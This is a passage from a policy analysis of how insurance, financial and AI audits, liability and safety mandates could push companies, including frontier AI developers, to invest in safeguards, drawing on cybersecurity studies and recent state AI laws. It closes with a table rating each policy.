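Insurance replaces a rare, large loss with a yearly premium. If insurers charged careful companies less, companies would have a reason to buy safeguards before their first incident. Gordon and colleagues recommend developing the insurance market for this reason, and suggest that insurers could offer discounts to companies that share incident data.

The simulation gives little support for this idea. Requiring every company to buy insurance left companies no better off, lowered their average security and made insurers about 10% richer. Selling insurance at cost led more companies to buy it, but mainly those that would otherwise have bought neither insurance nor security. Attackers had as much reason to attack as before.

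In *Ahead of the Breach*, Oyima-Antseleve (2023) examined security ratings for 1,500 large and medium-sized listed US companies from October 2022 to October 2023. Managers seemed to know how exposed their companies were, and many acted before a breach. Some strengthened their defenses, while others bought insurance or saved cash. Companies with insurance tended to have weaker security and suffer more attacks, so Oyima-Antseleve concluded that companies were using insurance in place of defenses.

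The same pattern would appear if companies with weak security were more likely to buy insurance, and one year of data is not enough to distinguish this from insured companies becoming careless. Insurers would need stricter policy conditions to address carelessness, but they could deal with risky customers by measuring security better and charging them more. Better measurement seems possible, since the company that supplied the ratings calculates that companies with its worst grade are 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as those with its best.

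Insurance also covers some of the losses that would otherwise lead a victim to invest in safeguards. According to figures Oyima-Antseleve cites, Target's breach initially cost the company $252 million. Insurance paid $90 million and tax deductions saved another $57 million, leaving $105 million, or about 0.1% of the year's sales.

Insurance is a poor fit for the worst AI failures. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. One flaw in a widely used model could also harm thousands of customers at once, which might bankrupt the insurer.

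### Audits of finances, and of AI

An audit can reveal weaknesses that a company had missed, and managers who expect one have a reason to fix problems beforehand. In *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, Liu (2023) tested whether ordinary financial audits improve security in this way. Auditors have to check who can access and change a company's financial data, and the same systems often hold customers' data.

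Clients of good auditors tend to have fewer breaches, but this may be because careful companies choose good auditors. Liu therefore used a change that clients did not choose. The US regulator of auditors began inspecting different audit firms in different years. Earlier research found that these inspections improved audits. After the regulator inspected an audit firm, that firm's clients became less likely to have a data breach than clients of firms it had not yet inspected.

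Liu also found that when one of an auditor's clients had a breach, its other clients later became less likely to have one. The effect took at least two years to appear. It held even for clients in other states, which makes it less likely that they had merely heard about the breach locally. Auditors may therefore help companies learn from each other's breaches, because they see weaknesses that companies are unlikely to show one another.

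Audits helped most at companies that already had strong internal controls. The companies that most needed help may therefore have benefited least, perhaps because they were less able or willing to act on what the auditors told them.

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A 2025 draft of a California bill would have required annual audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly's analysis, *SB 53*. These audits would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not include them.

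Liu's results suggest that Illinois should consider who inspects the auditors, since clients became safer after a regulator inspected the audit firms. AI auditors also have much less guidance than accountants, who can draw on detailed standards and decades of experience. An audit that only checks whether a developer follows its own protocols will miss any danger those protocols omit. But an auditor could have asked why OpenAI had no rule for stopping a test after a warning, and an auditor with several clients could have asked the others the same question.

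### Liability for harm to others

Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, so it addresses externalities more directly than the other policies do. It can lead a company to invest before it has an incident if its managers expect to pay for one. But the evidence that strict breach laws work comes from companies that had already had a breach. And in Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from deployers to the provider does not increase investment.

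Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that California weakened its law and gave up liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. SB 53 has civil penalties for breaking its rules, such as failing to report an incident, but these penalties do not compensate victims.

Liability is a weaker incentive when the possible harm exceeds what a developer is worth. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $20 million a year, or 2% of the expected harm. The gap is smaller for the richest developers, but no company could pay for the worst disasters. Victims may also be unable to prove that a particular model contributed to the harm.

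Liability can also discourage companies from sharing information, because anything they admit may help someone sue them. The aviation system reduces this problem by protecting people who report near misses but not those who cause accidents. An AI law could similarly prevent courts from using a near-miss report against a developer while leaving the developer fully liable for actual harm.

### Would companies comply only on paper?

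Companies may respond to a mandate by doing whatever satisfies the inspector. Kwon and Johnson's hospital study somewhat supports this concern, although mandates were still associated with fewer security failures overall.

In Gordon and colleagues' model, a mandate could make security worse. If a company has a fixed budget and already divides it well, a rule that makes it buy something else will leave it less secure. If it divides the budget badly, the rule could help or harm, depending on whether the regulator knows better than the company how to divide it. The risk is smaller when the company can increase its budget, because it does not have to give up a good safeguard to pay for the required one.

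SB 53 is particularly open to symbolic compliance because large developers write their own safety frameworks. Developers must follow these frameworks and may not make materially misleading statements about doing so, which gives earlier voluntary promises some legal force. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the easiest way for it to avoid breaking its commitments is to weaken them.

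However, the evidence suggests that mandates can do more than produce paperwork. OSHA's press releases were followed by fewer violations and fewer serious accidents, and better financial audits were followed by fewer data breaches, although preventing breaches was not their main purpose. In both cases, outsiders checked what companies did. A regulator could do the same for AI by measuring how long a developer takes to stop an agent in an unannounced drill, instead of asking whether the developer has a written plan for doing so.

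The table rates each policy on how strong the evidence is that it affects safeguards or safety, and on how well it suits severe AI failures that have rarely or never happened.

| Policy | What it supplies | Strength of evidence | Fit to rare, severe AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Information | Weak: a worked example and executives' opinions | Poor, because there are few disasters to learn from |
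| Confidential near-miss reporting | Information | Limited: long use in aviation, but no comparison group | Good, if experts analyze the reports and developers see the lessons |
| AI incident reporting laws | Information | Too new to judge | Limited, because most definitions require serious harm |
| Publicizing violations | Urgency | Strong for workplace safety | Fair, if there are clear standards and someone has leverage over developers |
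| Outside testing | Urgency and information | Limited: a few recent cases | Good for dangers that testers can provoke safely |
| Incident exercises | Urgency | Very weak | Fair for limiting harm, poor for finding unknown dangers |
| Minimum spending | Cost | Weak: one simplified simulation | Poor for malfunctions, better for organized attacks |
| Insurance | Cost | Fairly weak, and mostly unfavorable | Poor, because insurers lack data and losses could be too large |
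| Audits | Information and cost | Fairly strong for data breaches | Good, if auditors look beyond the developer's own rules |
| Liability | Cost | Mixed, mostly from companies already breached | Limited, because harm could exceed what a developer can pay |
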